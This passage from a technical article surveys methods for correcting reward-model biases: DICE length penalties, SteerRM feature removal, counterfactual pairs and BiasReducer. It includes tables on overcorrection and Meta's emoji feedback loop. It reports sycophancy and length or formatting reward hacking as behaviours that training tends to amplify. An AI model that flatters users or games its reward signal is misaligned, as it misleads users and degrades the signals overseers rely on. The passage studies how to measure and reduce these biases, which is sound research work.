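Sycophancy, as judged by Claude, also fell after training with the edited reward model. This measure is broader than whether a reward model prefers a user's wrong answer, so the drop doesn't show that the bias found in *One Bias After Another* is gone.

### Overcorrection

A correction can replace one bias with its opposite. For example, *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes DICE, a method that uses a DPO-trained model to score its own responses and subtracts a fixed penalty for each character. DICE pairs the highest-scoring response to each prompt with the lowest-scoring one and uses the pairs for further training. The researchers tuned the penalty until the preferred and rejected responses had about the same average length, then tried doubling it.

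| Length penalty | Win rate | Length-corrected win rate | Average length (no penalty = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | 13.3% | 100 |
| Tuned | 19.3% | 18.9% | 82 |
| Doubled | 9.1% | 14.4% | 34 |

Doubling the penalty cut the average length to about a third and the win rate to less than half of its tuned value. The tuned penalty can also be too strong for some prompts, because if the better answers in a dataset need more words, making the average lengths equal penalizes those answers.

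SteerRM can overcorrect too. Sun and colleagues took the formatting features they had found in one reward model and removed them from another, Tulu. Tulu's accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% on Hard but fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on Easy. It also fell by 10 points on Normal, so the edit had removed information about content as well. The overcorrection would not have shown up in tests that only include cases like the Hard split, because a reward model that always chose the plainer response would score perfectly on them.

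Each method has a different safeguard:

| Method | How it tries to avoid overcorrection | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| DICE | Stops increasing the penalty when preferred and rejected responses have equal average length | Better answers may need more words |
| Counterfactual pairs | Compares responses of similar length, so no example teaches that shorter is better | Shortening a response may remove useful detail |
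| *One Bias After Another* | Finds the direction using answers that are all correct, and can raise or lower the scores of long answers | The direction may carry useful information in other tasks |
| SteerRM | Removes only ten features, found by comparing the same words with and without markup | Another reward model may use those features to judge content |
| BiasReducer | Limits how much accuracy an edit may cost on held-out preferences | Those preferences may share the bias |

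### Why fixing the reward model may not be enough

In Meta's emoji experiment, emoji use more than doubled during training although the reward model had no access to emojis. Nie and colleagues attribute the rise to the conversation histories in the training prompts, since a character that used emojis in its last three messages will probably use them in the next.

In a product like Meta's, this can become a loop. Meta trained each version on recent conversations, because prompts from the latest model's traffic led to more engagement than older ones. A habit in one version therefore enters the prompts for the next. Long earlier answers could lead to long later ones in the same way.

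Copying doesn't fully explain the rise, because the model presumably copied earlier turns before this training began. Something in the training must have strengthened the habit. Shapira and colleagues found that a trait becomes more common if it goes with high reward. This could be happening here if playful messages score well and also tend to contain emojis, even though the emojis aren't in the reward model's input. Training two models with the same reward, one on the original histories and one on histories without emojis, would separate these explanations.

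Either way, correcting the reward model alone would not have been enough, and Meta now cleans its training prompts as well. A program that removed overused phrases such as "OMG" from prompts and fine-tuning data helped reduce repetitive phrases in live conversations by 60%. Because the program cleaned both, the reduction doesn't show how much of the problem came from conversation histories.

### Which methods have been tried on passive signals

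Researchers have tested the five methods in the table above only on explicit preferences or on reward models trained with them. Corrections designed for passive signals mostly come from other fields. Duration quantiles worked on real watch times, and search researchers developed propensity weighting for clicks. For AI responses, Wang and colleagues tested their propensity method on simulated copying. On MultiPref, comparing each rater's real response times with one another didn't make those times useful.

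Meta's monitoring comes closest to a correction for passive signals in a working chatbot. Meta used predictions of whether users would continue the conversation to help select training responses, and checked whether the chosen responses differed from the rejected ones in length, formatting or emoji use. This check can reveal a bias, but it doesn't measure how much of the difference is justified by quality.

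In principle, a developer could apply BiasReducer or SteerRM to a reward model trained on dwell time, since both edit a finished model. But BiasReducer limits how much accuracy the model can lose on held-out labels. If those labels also came from dwell time, removing the preference for length would lower the measured accuracy, so the limit could preserve the bias. The developer would have to choose the strength of the edit using other labels, such as whether people in the padding test managed to reset the router.
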